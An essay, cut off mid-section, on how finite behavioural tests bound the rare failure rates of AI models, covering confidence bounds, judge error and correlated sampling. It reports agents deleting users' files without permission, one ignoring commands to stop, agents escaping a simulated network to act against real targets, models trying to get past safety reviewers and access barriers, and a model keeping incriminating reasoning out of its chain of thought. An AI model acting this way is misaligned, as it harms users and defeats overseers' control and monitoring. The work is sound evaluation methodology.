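# Inferring general behavioural rules for an AI model from finite tests, and detecting rare or internal failures

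## What a test sample is a sample of

In a behavioural evaluation, people run an AI model on a set of prompts or tasks and record how often its output fails some standard. Developers and regulators use these tests to support behavioural rules, which are general statements about what a model does over a stated range of inputs. One such rule is that a model never gives out instructions for a chemical weapon; another is that it invents a legal citation less than once in ten thousand uses. Nobody can run a model on every possible prompt, so a rule nearly always covers more inputs than were tested. Other fields have the same difficulty with events too rare to watch for directly. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of commercial aircraft accidents and faults in high-volume manufacturing.

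### From one prompt to a failure rate

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software around it draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Dorman and colleagues write the probability of a whole answer as the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. One prompt therefore has a distribution of possible answers, and two runs on the same prompt can produce different ones. A setting called temperature controls how much the answers vary. At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt always gives the same answer.

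To test the model, an evaluator draws a prompt x from an input distribution D, which assigns a probability to each possible prompt or task. The evaluator samples an output o and passes it to a judge B, which may be a person, a program or another model. B(o) equals 1 if the output counts as a failure and 0 if it does not. For a fixed prompt, the probability that a sampled answer is a failure is the per-prompt failure probability, p(x). Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this quantity the elicitation probability, and Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, call it query-risk. The failure rate F is its average over the input distribution:

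F = Σ D(x) · p(x), summed over all prompts x.

Different patterns of failure can produce the same average failure rate. Suppose F is one in 10,000. Every prompt might have a one-in-10,000 chance of failing, or one prompt in 10,000 might fail every time while the rest never fail, or one prompt in 100 might fail once in 100 tries. A user who keeps sending the same prompt that can fail would see it fail at a very different rate in each case.

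*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as random draws from a much larger, unseen population of questions. It splits the score on each question into a mean for that question plus random noise from sampling the answer. The variance of a single score is then the variance of the question means plus the average variance of the noise. Averaging the scores from several answers to each question reduces only the noise. If one prompt in 10,000 always fails and the others never do, there is no noise, so the evaluator learns no more from a hundred answers per prompt than from one.

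*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) is a guide written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It distinguishes benchmark accuracy, a model's performance on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, its performance on the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is harder to estimate because the choice of questions adds uncertainty. In an example from *New Report*, NIST's summary of the guide, a set of models averaged roughly 83% on two groups of tasks, one about reading simple tables and one about the validity of logical arguments. The models' results on the table tasks varied less between attempts at the same question, but more between questions, than their results on the logic tasks.

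Test prompts are rarely drawn at random from real use. People write them, often to be difficult, so the population behind the sample is roughly the set of prompts they might have written. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the company's current flagship model, states that OpenAI built several of its test sets around cases that earlier models handled badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

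A failure rate has a definite meaning only for a given input distribution and a given judge. Angell and colleagues use a judge with five possible scores from 0 to 1 and count an answer as harmful if it scores at least 0.75. A different cut-off would give a different failure rate for the same model. In one measurement, Jones and colleagues count an answer about making chlorine gas as useful if it contains the word "bleach", which would also count a warning never to mix bleach with other cleaners.

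### Four kinds of rule

One example is an office assistant, a language model with tools that let it read, edit and delete files on a user's computer. The failure of interest is deleting the user's files without permission. NDTV's *Professor Asked Claude For Help. It Deleted His Lecture Notes Instead* reports that William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude to update the page numbers in some old lecture notes. He returned from lunch to find his current syllabus and a set of notes gone, though he later recovered them from Dropbox. In OpenAI's simulated workplace tests, the older model GPT-5.6 Sol took a destructive action in 2.9% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 0.0%. OpenAI's table gives these rates to one decimal place, so 0.0% covers any observed rate below one in 2,000.

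An example of a universal rule is that the assistant never deletes a user's files without permission. One unauthorised deletion within the range the rule covers refutes it. Baude's case refutes the rule for the model and set-up he was using, but not for another company's assistant. Clean results, meaning test runs with no observed failure, cannot prove the rule unless the tests cover every case in its range. A standard language model also gives every token a nonzero probability, so unless the software cuts off the unlikely ones, "never" is strictly false of almost any output, and the remaining question is how small the probability is.

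A statistical rule sets a numerical limit on how often something happens, such as that in ordinary office use, the assistant deletes files without permission in at most one use in 10,000. No single observation refutes this rule. If the true rate were exactly one in 10,000, a batch of 100 uses would still contain a deletion about 1% of the time. A deletion within the first 100 uses is nevertheless strong evidence against the rule, and confidence bounds, which turn counts of failures into limits on a rate, measure how strong that evidence is. The phrase "in ordinary office use" is also necessary because it specifies the input distribution.

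A conditional rule ties a failure to a circumstance. OpenAI ran its workplace tests a second time with a confirmation policy in the model's instructions, which told it when to stop and ask for the user's approval. The rate of destructive actions fell to 0.0% for all four models, from between 2.4% and 2.9% for the three older ones. That suggests a rule: the assistant deletes files without permission only when the policy is missing. One unauthorised deletion with the policy in place would refute it. Runs without the policy can't refute it, whether or not the assistant deletes files, because the rule doesn't imply a failure every time the policy is missing. Tests of the rule therefore need the policy in place. The same results would also fit a different rule, that any mention of approval in the prompt is enough to prevent unauthorised deletions. An evaluator can choose between the two only with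 runs where the prompt mentions approval but doesn't include the policy.

Dispositional rules describe a standing tendency, such as "it is honest" or, for the assistant, "it is careful with other people's files". No single observation refutes such a rule either, since a careful agent can slip. In its message to Baude, the assistant blamed the deletion on its own "carelessness", but this is weak evidence about the cause because the message was produced by the same token-by-token sampling as everything else. The content of a dispositional rule is what it predicts in situations nobody has tested yet. OpenAI makes this kind of inference when it treats deception of users as a plausible proxy for a model's general tendency to put finishing the task ahead of other safety considerations.

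Two other tests in the same document show how far such an inference can go wrong. In one, models faced a refusal from Auto-review, a second model that blocks unsafe commands in OpenAI's coding tool Codex. In the other, they faced barriers in the work environment, such as access-denied errors. Astra never tried to get round Auto-review, but it tried to get round the environmental barriers in 19% of runs, so the general rule that it respects restrictions fits only the first result. The claim that Astra respects restrictions more than Sol does is better supported, because Sol tried to get round Auto-review in 5% of runs and the environmental barriers in 64%, and OpenAI constructed both tests after Astra's training had finished.

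### Where a rare failure comes from

Suppose the assistant deletes files without permission once in a million uses. It matters a great deal how that one use comes about.

A failure may be a rare answer to a common prompt. For example, thousands of users might ask a model for new page numbers, and in one run an unlikely token leads to a delete command. Angell and colleagues measured how often a single try can miss rare failures. They gave 313 undisguised harmful requests to five openly available models with safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B always took the most probable token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 sampled answers per request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. Between the same two conditions, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 1.6% to 63.9%, and Olmo-3-7B from 0.3% to 17.9%.

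Counts like these require a very accurate judge. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would, through that error alone, make nearly two thirds of the requests appear to have produced a harmful answer. Olmo's low figure suggests that the judge errs less often than that, at least on Olmo's answers, but judge error may still account for some of the rise.

A failure may be rare because the prompts that trigger it are rare. Wu and Hilton (2024) isolate this case in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They run small models at temperature zero, so the input determines whether the model produces the target output, and the only randomness is in which input is drawn. Their target outputs have probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They note that when a probability is far below one over the number of samples, the sample average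 is almost always zero and cannot distinguish 10⁻¹⁰ from 10⁻²⁰.

TechRadar's *'I broke something'* reports that a developer told a coding assistant to make repairs on copies of his files and leave the originals alone. Ten of the eleven jobs went smoothly. The last involved a test folder with 614 Windows "junctions", which look like ordinary folders but point to another place on the disk. The assistant's clean-up followed them and deleted 48,218 live files. The report is based on the developer's own Reddit post. If most reruns of the same job would end the same way, the failure was rare because such folders were rare among the jobs. It would then be common at a firm that uses junctions everywhere. Distribution shift, a difference between the inputs in testing and those in use, is so damaging because it can make rare failures common in this way. Wu and Hilton add that an adversary can cause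 such a shift deliberately.

A test can also leave out some conditions altogether. 24tv.ua's *Claude Code удалил 48 000 файлов пользователя без его согласия* recounts how Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta, tried the assistant OpenClaw on a test email account, where it worked correctly. When she moved it to her real inbox in February 2026, it began deleting and archiving hundreds of messages and continued despite her commands to stop. If the cause was something present only in the real inbox, it had zero probability under the test distribution, and a million more runs on the test account would not have revealed the failure. The missing condition can also be a deliberately planted trigger, or the absence of signs that a test is under way.

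A single incident seldom shows whether the input or the model's answer was rare. An evaluator who has kept the prompt and the state of the files can rerun the case many times. If the model fails often, that suggests the input was the rare part, and the next step is to check whether the test distribution could have produced it. If the failure hardly ever recurs, the answer was the rare part.

### Failures that stay inside

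An internal failure occurs when the model's processing is bad but the sampled output looks acceptable. For example, an assistant might delete only files that the user has released for deletion, but internally choose them by age rather than by permission. As long as the old files happen to be the released ones, every output passes. The judge B evaluates only the output, so p(x) is zero on all these prompts, and more sampling from them will not change that. The fault affects the output only when the user wants to keep an old file.

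Many current models write a chain of thought, or working text, before the answer, and a judge can read both. OpenAI judged its simulated Codex traffic this way. But the chain of thought is also sampled output, and it may not reflect the computation that produced the answer. OpenAI reports that Astra has more control over its chain of thought than Sol had and is less likely to put incriminating information there.

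An evaluator's access to the model therefore limits what they can look for. With black-box access, they see only inputs and outputs, but can still find rare answers and rare prompts given enough runs. White-box access adds the model's weights (the numbers fixed by training) and its activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input). Evaluators need this access to examine the processing directly, for example by training a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as input.

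### Why one in a million matters

If each use fails with probability F, the expected number of failures in n uses is n × F. If the uses are also independent, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − F)ⁿ. Jones and colleagues call this chance the aggregate risk. For a particular set of prompts, they write it as one minus the product of the terms 1 − p(x), where p(x) is the chance that prompt x produces a failure. For a failure rate of one in a million, the figures are as follows.

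| Uses | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | 10 | 99.995% |
| 1,000,000,000 | 1,000 | practically 100% |

For the numbers in the middle row, Angell and colleagues approximate the chance as n × F, which equals 1. But n × F is the expected number of failures, and it approximates the chance only when it is far below one.

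It also matters whether failures are independent. If the assistant's deletions came in batches of 100, each set off by a single firm's file server, a million uses would still bring one expected deletion on average, but the chance of seeing any would drop to about 1%. The assistant would look safe in most periods, and then one firm would lose many files at once.

Jones and colleagues say that typical evaluation sets contain hundreds to thousands of queries, whereas deployment involves billions a day. If each use has a one-in-a-million chance of an unauthorised deletion, independent of other uses, a test of 1,000 prompts would show no deletions 99.9% of the time. A test the size of OpenAI's Codex simulation, which used more than 54,000 tasks, would still show none about 95% of the time. At the same rate, a billion uses would produce about 1,000 unauthorised deletions.

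## How many tests a claim needs

Finding no failures on 1,000 prompts can't support the claim that an assistant deletes files without permission less than once in a million uses, but it is strong evidence against much higher rates. If the assistant did this once in 100 uses, the chance of 1,000 trials in a row without a failure would be about 0.004%.

### What a clean result rules out

Suppose an evaluator runs n trials, each on a prompt drawn independently from the input distribution, and the judge finds no failure. If the failure rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance shrinks as p grows, and the 95% upper bound is the value of p at which it has shrunk to 5%:

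(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for more than a few dozen trials the bound is very close to 3/n. This "rule of three" comes from medical statistics. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a preprint from the research arm of the company APIsec, traces it to a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound | As a frequency |
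|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | one in 34 |
| 520 | 0.57% | one in 174 |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | one in 701 |
| 54,000 | 0.0055% | one in 18,000 |
| 2,995,731 | 0.0001% | one in a million |

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A model that fails once in every 174 uses on average could still complete a test of that size without a failure.

The 95% means that if the true rate is at or above the bound, a clean result comes up at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% probability of lying below the bound, which would also depend on what the evaluator had reason to believe beforehand. An evaluator who starts by treating every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely can conclude that the rate has a 95% probability of lying below almost the same bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/(n+1)).

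To have a good chance of passing such a test, a model must fail much less often than the claim states. If the true failure rate is exactly one in a million, three million trials have only a 5% chance of producing no failures. For an 80% chance, the true rate has to be about one in 13 million. The developer can plan for one or two failures by running more trials. The test needs about 4.7 million trials to support the claim after one failure, and about 6.3 million after two.

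### When some trials fail

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests how well AI agents carry out cyberattacks on simulated networks. In July 2026 it found that some agents had left the simulation and acted against real people and organisations on the internet. This happened in 10 of 122 runs (8.2%), according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

The textbook interval around an observed proportion p̂ is p̂ ± 1.96 · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), which here runs from 3.3% to 13.1%. It works badly for rare events, and for a clean result it shrinks to exactly zero. The Wilson interval avoids this by calculating the standard error from each candidate rate p instead of from p̂. It keeps every p for which

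|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n).

Solving this for 10 failures in 122 runs gives 4.5% to 14.4%.

That interval covers seven models and two simulated networks combined. AISI attributes the incidents in one run to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest to Anthropic's Mythos 5, so the counts split as follows.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Observed rate | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
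| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 11.4% to 35.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.5% to 14.5% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8.0% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.5% to 14.4% |

The pooled rate is too low for Mythos 5 and probably too high for most of the others. It also depends on how many runs each model got. If AISI had divided its runs equally among the seven models, the same individual rates would have given a pooled rate of 3.4%. The five models with no incidents had fewer than nine runs each on average, and nine runs without an incident are compatible with a failure rate as high as 28%.

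Even for this mixture of models, the interval is too narrow because the runs influenced one another. One agent left accounts and files on GitHub with instructions, and later agents used them. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task seem impossible within the permitted scope. AISI had deliberately opened internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards, so none of these figures gives a rate for the public versions of the models.

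### How far a clean result should move the odds

An upper bound doesn't tell a regulator how much more confident to be after a clean result. Kaur calculates this by comparing two hypotheses, that the failure rate is p and that it is half of p. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result under the higher rate divided by its probability under the lower one:

Λ = [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ.

Multiplying the prior odds of the higher rate by Λ gives the new odds. If the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, a run of 520 prompts has a 59.4% chance of being clean under the higher rate and a 77.1% chance under the lower, so Λ is 0.77. After a clean run, someone who had thought the two rates equally likely would give the higher one a probability of 43.5%, only slightly below the original 50%.

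Setting Λ to a half or a tenth and solving for n gives the number of clean trials needed to shift the odds twofold or tenfold. Kaur uses these numbers to set out the claims that a clean result supports, from weakest to strongest. The published sample sizes match the formulas, and the last column below applies them to a rate of one in a million.

| Claim | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a million |
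|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound of about 3/n on the rate | any n | any n | any n | any n | any n |
| Odds shift twofold towards the lower rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 | 1.39 million |
| A model with this rate passes clean less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 | 3.00 million |
| Odds shift tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 | 4.61 million |
| Odds shift a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 | 9.21 million |

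Kaur concludes that current public test suites, which have up to 2,100 prompts, support every claim in the table at a rate of one in 100, the first two at one in 1,000, and only an upper bound at lower rates. This is true of the largest suite, but AdvBench's 520 prompts are too few to support a claim of a hundredfold shift at one in 100 or a twofold shift at one in 1,000.

Kaur compares a failure rate with half that rate, which requires roughly twice as many trials as comparing it with a rate near zero. For a failure rate of one in 100, shifting the odds tenfold takes 458 clean trials with Kaur's comparison and 230 with the other. The ratio also compares only the two rates chosen, and the true rate may be neither.

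One failure in n trials gives a likelihood ratio of 2 · [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ⁻¹ for a failure rate of p against a rate of p/2. With 520 trials and rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 1.54, so the failure is stronger evidence than a clean result would have been. The two are equally strong when the higher rate is about 0.69/n, which Kaur calls the crossing rate. For 520 trials, this is one in 750. Far below the crossing rate, a clean result is very weak evidence. When the higher rate is one in 100,000, a clean result changes the odds by about 0.3%, while a single failure nearly doubles them.

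Kaur says that above the crossing rate, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure. The calculation is correct, but above twice the crossing rate both results favour the lower failure rate. For example, a test of 520 prompts should produce about five failures at a rate of 1% and about three at 0.5%. A single failure therefore favours the 0.5% rate by a factor of 6.8, and a clean result favours it by a factor of 13.7. A clean result outweighs a failure that counts against the model only when the higher of the two rates is between one in 750 and one in 375.

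Kaur also audited eight public test suites, using only their sizes and a set of assumed failure rates. In one calculation, one model fails 1% of the time and another 0.5%, and an evaluator tests for a difference at the 5% significance level. The chance of detecting this difference is 14.9% with the 250 safe prompts of XSTest, 18.7% with HarmBench's 400 prompts, 22.6% with AdvBench and 59.3% with the 2,100 questions of SafetyBench's Chinese subset. These figures come from simulations, and a standard approximation agrees with them to within two percentage points. An 80% chance would take about 3,700 prompts per model.

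Ruling out a high failure rate for a single model takes fewer prompts. Seven of the eight suites have the 299 prompts needed to rule out a failure rate of one in 100. But a model that fails on one prompt in 1,000 would still pass all of AdvBench 59% of the time, and all 313 prompts of another suite, StrongREJECT, 73% of the time. The suites also measure different things, as Kaur acknowledges. XSTest's safe prompts test for needless refusals. SafetyBench, the largest suite in the audit, is a multiple-choice test of knowledge, so it doesn't measure how often a model produces harmful text.

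### Very low rates and prior evidence

Kaur assumes that an evaluator can afford at most 100,000 independent trials. With that limit, no clean result can shift the odds even twofold for rates below about one in 72,000, so Kaur recommends that developers rely on other kinds of evidence for those rates. The limit is a judgement about cost, and Angell and colleagues sampled more than three million answers per model, though from only 313 prompts.

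Engineers who certify flight-control computers faced a much stricter version of the problem decades earlier. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must be at most one in a billion. A system that only just met that standard would run for about ten billion hours, or 1.1 million years, on average before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait for the first failure to 114 years, but one failure would still be too few for a reliable estimate.

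Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but can be tested quickly. If a system handles one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 1.3 years. They add that someone must also check whether each output is correct, which often takes longer than running the program.

Language models have some of this advantage, because a developer can run many copies at once. Three million hour-long tasks would take 342 years one after another, but twelve and a half days on 10,000 copies. A rich developer with a fast judge could therefore test for a failure rate of one in a million, but testing for one in a billion would take three billion tasks.

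Developers usually repair the faults they find, which makes it harder to work out how many tests a claim needs. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give test data from a command and control system whose faults were fixed as they appeared. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the total testing time rose almost twelvefold, while the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Frequent faults show up early, so later repairs remove rarer ones and improve the system less. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to gain confidence in the repair except another long run without failures. Retraining an AI model can introduce new faults too, so an evaluator can't simply add the failure-free trials from before retraining to those from after it.

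Prior evidence can reduce the amount of testing needed. Kaur illustrates this with a decision rule. Suppose a regulator considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one. Release is then justified once the odds are at least 100 to one in favour of the lower failure rate. If the odds start even, testing must shift them a hundredfold, which at one in 10,000 takes about 92,000 trials without a failure. If earlier evidence had already put the odds at nine to one, about 48,000 would be enough. If it had put them at 100 to one, it would justify release without any further tests.

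That evidence has to be as strong as the testing it replaces. Experience with an earlier model counts only to the extent that the new model fails in the same ways and about as often, which is part of what the evaluator is trying to find out. The choice of prior affects the result even when the prior is meant to be neutral. After 520 clean trials, treating all failure rates as equally likely gives a 95% upper limit on the failure rate of 0.57%. Jeffreys' prior, another standard choice, puts more weight on rates near 0 and 1 and gives about 0.37%.

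Littlewood and Strigini examined sources of confidence other than testing, including models of a system's structure and arguments from good engineering practice. They concluded that combining these with testing lets engineers demonstrate higher reliability, but not as high as the most critical systems require.

### Many answers from few prompts

All the sample sizes so far assume independent trials. Evaluators often sample the same prompt many times, and those answers tend to succeed or fail together. The intraclass correlation ρ measures how strongly. It is the share of the total variation in outcomes that comes from differences between prompts:

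ρ = Var(p(x)) / (F(1 − F)),

where p(x) is the per-prompt failure probability and F the failure rate. If every prompt has the same chance of failing, ρ is 0. If each prompt either always fails or never does, ρ is 1.

If each prompt is answered m times, the average of n answers is about as precise as the average of n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent trials, where ρ is the correlation between answers to the same prompt. This number is the effective sample size. For 1,000 answers from 50 prompts, m is 20. If ρ is 0.5, the divisor is 10.5 and the effective sample size is about 95.

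Putting 95 into the formula for a clean result raises the upper bound from 0.30% to 3.1%. Kaur warns that this substitution is only a rough guide, because the effective sample size measures the precision of an average, not the chance of seeing no failures. The better method is to model how p(x) varies between prompts, though the answer depends on the model. Suppose some prompts fail half the time and the rest never do, which also gives a ρ of about 0.5 when failures are rare. A bad prompt would almost certainly fail at least once in twenty answers, so a clean run shows that none of the 50 was bad. With 95% confidence, at most 5.8% of all prompts are then bad, and the failure rate is at most half that, 2.9%. A beta-binomial model, which lets p(x) vary smoothly between 0 and 1, gives a bound of 1.7% for the same correlation.

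An evaluator can't estimate ρ from a clean result. When every answer passes, there is no variation to divide between prompts and answers, and the data fit ρ = 0 as well as ρ = 1. The estimate has to come from runs that did contain failures, perhaps of an earlier model or a related behaviour. Without such an estimate, it is safer to count only one answer per prompt, which gives 50 trials and a bound of 5.8% that holds for any ρ. When the aim is to estimate a failure rate, new prompts are therefore more useful than the same number of extra answers to the old ones.

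Prompts can also be related to each other, because test suites often contain many variations on one template. If AdvBench's 520 prompts came in families of ten, with a correlation of only 0.1 within each family, they would provide about as much information as 274 independent prompts.

Published results often leave out the information needed for this adjustment. Kaur's example is Anthropic's 2023 document on its model Claude 2, which reports that 4 of 328 held-out prompts produced an answer judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic sampled five answers per prompt, 1,640 in all, but reported only how many prompts produced such an answer. The prompt counts give an interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts with a harmful answer. The share of individual answers that were harmful would better reflect what users receive, but it can't be calculated from the report.

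### What repeated sampling has found

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) measured how often a model switches between refusing and helping when given the same harmful request repeatedly. The study gave 876 requests from AdvBench and HarmBench to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. (A seed is the number that starts the random draws.) Another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each of the 70,080 answers as a refusal, partial help or compliance.

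Between 18% and 28% of requests, depending on the model, received more than one label. Some of these requests only switched between refusal and partial help, so when Larsen counted partial help as refusal, the average share of requests with mixed labels fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. Higher temperatures usually made the labels less stable. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of requests with mixed labels across the five seeds rose from 5.1% at temperature zero to 23.6% at temperature one.

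Running a test at temperature zero doesn't guarantee that a second run will give the same result. Changing the seed should in theory have no effect at this setting, but small rounding differences on the graphics processors can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and the answers then diverge. At temperature zero, Llama gave five identical answers to 73% of the requests, and Qwen 2.5 7B to only 18%.

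Larsen also asked how often a single answer matches the majority label of all five. For Llama, judged by a larger Llama model, they matched 98.7% of the time at temperature zero and 90.3% at temperature one. These figures are slightly inflated because the single answer is one of the five. Larsen recommends at least three answers per request when using several temperatures. This is reasonable advice for finding a model's usual response, but the majority label can miss rare failures, since a request that produces compliance 4 times in 20 would count as refused.

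Of the 3,504 combinations of model and request, 454 produced at least one compliant answer. Half of these should produce one within about two tries. The other 3,050 combinations produced only refusals or partial answers in 20 tries, which is compatible with a compliance probability of up to 14% for each combination.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) tested four models on 90 prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories. A shallow test took three answers per prompt at temperature zero, and a deeper one took 100 at temperature zero, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8. The models' average safety scores in the shallow test ranged from about 0.77 to 0.99. Every model had fewer prompts without any failure in the deeper test than in the shallow one.

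That drop is partly arithmetic. A prompt that fails 1% of the time will pass all three of three tries 97% of the time, but all 100 of 100 tries only 37% of the time. Three answers per prompt give the same failure rate on average as 100 if the judge and the settings are the same, so the drop doesn't mean that the shallow test underestimated the rate. The additional answers help identify which prompts can fail, but they add much less to the precision of the overall rate. If answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.5, Broadwater's 9,000 answers per model at temperature zero would give only as precise an estimate as about 178 independent ones.

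In Broadwater's preliminary test, Gemma 3N's failure rate rose with temperature, from 5.5% at 0 to 7.6% at 1. In the main comparison, raising the temperature from 0 to 0.8 barely changed the failure rates of three models, while the fourth, GPT-OSS-20B, fell from about 8% to about 3%. An evaluator therefore can't assume that the failure rate measured at one temperature is the highest the model would show at others.

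The definition of failure made more difference than the temperature. When only harmful answers counted, Gemma failed 5.4% of the time at temperature zero and GPT-OSS 1.3%, a ratio of about four. Adding answers that should have been refusals raised the ratio to eleven. Adding incoherent answers brought it down to two and a half, because 6% of GPT-OSS's answers were incoherent and almost none of Gemma's were.

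### Many categories and stopping early

Developers usually test several kinds of harm and report a result for each. SafetyBench has 300 questions in each of seven categories, so no failures in one category supports an upper bound of 1.0% on the failure rate for that category. No failures across all 2,100 questions supports a bound of 0.14%, but only on the average across the seven categories. The failure rate in one category could be seven times that average if the model never failed in the others.

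Each 95% bound also has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so with 20 independent categories, the chance that all 20 bounds hold can be as low as 36%. To be 95% confident in all of them at once, an evaluator can divide the 5% by the number of categories, which is called the Bonferroni correction. For 20 categories, the bound after n clean trials in each becomes about 6/n instead of 3/n. Similarly, if a developer tests for a change between two versions of a model in 20 such categories, each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64% when nothing has changed.

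The formulas for a fixed number of trials are also invalid when the evaluator uses the results to decide when to stop testing. Suppose a model's true failure rate is 1%. The chance of 299 clean trials in a row is just under 5%, so such a run is good evidence against that rate. But if the evaluator blames each failure on a bad prompt or a faulty set-up, starts again, and reports the first clean run of 299, the chance of getting such a run within ten attempts is about 40%.

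Stopping at the first failure causes the opposite error. If the failure comes on trial T, the natural estimate of the rate is 1/T, but early failures pull the average estimate up. When the true rate is one in 1,000, the estimate is on average about seven times too high. The simplest remedy is to fix the number of trials in advance and report every run, including abandoned ones. An evaluator who wants to check the results five times during testing can use a 99% bound, about 4.6/n, at each check, which keeps the overall chance of error within 5%.

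Bayesian methods allow more flexibility, because the updated probabilities depend on the results and not on the plan for stopping. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this flexibility to choose which prompt to run next. It describes the uncertainty about each prompt's chance of showing some behaviour with a beta distribution, a curve over the values between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two parameters, α and β. If the behaviour appears in r of n answers, the parameters become α + r and β + n − r. The aim might be to count the prompts on which a model succeeds at least 95% of the time. At each step, the algorithm picks the prompt whose next answer is expected to most reduce the uncertainty in that count.

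On two sets of agent tasks, the version of the method that always picked the most promising prompt needed 43% to 44% fewer answers than dividing the tests evenly between prompts. On MT-Bench, a set of conversation prompts used to compare two models, it needed less than half as many. It offered little advantage on JailbreakBench, where GPT-4o mini refused almost all of 100 harmful prompts. Tests for rare failures usually have the same problem, because nearly every prompt gives the same result and there is little to show where further testing would help.

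The choice of prior also matters more with many prompts. Kher and colleagues treat the prompts as independent. If an evaluator did this with a flat prior for each prompt, the estimated average failure rate would still be 8.3% after ten clean answers to each of 100 prompts. This is because each flat prior has the effect of one imaginary failure and one imaginary success, which adds 100 of each to the 1,000 clean answers. A statistical model that shares information between prompts would avoid this, but the evaluator would have to justify its assumption about how much the prompts have in common.

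### Errors by the judge

A judge can miss failures and flag harmless answers. Its sensitivity is the share of real failures it catches, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless answers it flags. Suppose the assistant deletes files without permission once in 100,000 uses, and a judge with 80% sensitivity and a false-positive rate of one in 1,000 reviews a million uses.

| | Number | Flagged |
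|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 10 | 8 |
| Harmless uses | 999,990 | about 1,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | about 1,008 |

Fewer than one flag in 100 is a real failure, and the raw count overstates the failure rate a hundredfold. An evaluator who knew both error rates could in principle correct for them with

F = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate).

The correction is useless at these numbers. Chance alone would make the number of false flags vary by about 32 from one run to the next, so eight real flags could not be distinguished from that variation. The false-positive rate is also an estimate, and if the true rate were 1.1 in 1,000, the judge would raise 100 more false flags, more than ten times the number of real ones.

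People can instead read the 1,008 flagged cases, which is far less work than reading a million. If they can recognise a failure, they would find the eight real ones, but not the two that the judge missed. A second automated judge would cut the false flags to about one if its errors were independent of the first judge's. Two language models reading the same text are unlikely to err independently, since an ambiguous answer may mislead both.

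In Larsen's data, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B judged the same 35,005 answers and gave the same label to 89.1% of them. Haiku labelled 8.3% of the answers compliant and Llama 5.6%. Of the 3,453 answers that at least one judge labelled compliant, both did so for 1,417. Haiku also sometimes gave different labels to identical answers. This happened for nine of the 154 requests to which Qwen 2.5 had given the same answer five times.

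Missed failures also weaken a clean result. If the judge catches 80% of failures, a bound of one in a million takes about 3.7 million unflagged trials instead of three million. The 80% has to come from tests on known failures. If the judge caught 40 out of 50, the Wilson interval for its sensitivity runs from 67% to 89%, and at the low end the evaluator would need about 4.5 million trials. The known failures must also resemble the ones the evaluator is looking for. If a judge detects delete commands but not files overwritten with blank text, its sensitivity to overwrites is zero, and no number of clean trials would limit how often they could be happening.

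## Failures that ordinary test sampling does not reveal

When a test finds no failures, the result puts an upper bound on the failure rate only for the kind of input the evaluator sampled. More runs on Summer Yue's test email account would have tightened the bound for that account, but not for the real inbox where her assistant failed.

### A trigger that is rare in testing and common in use

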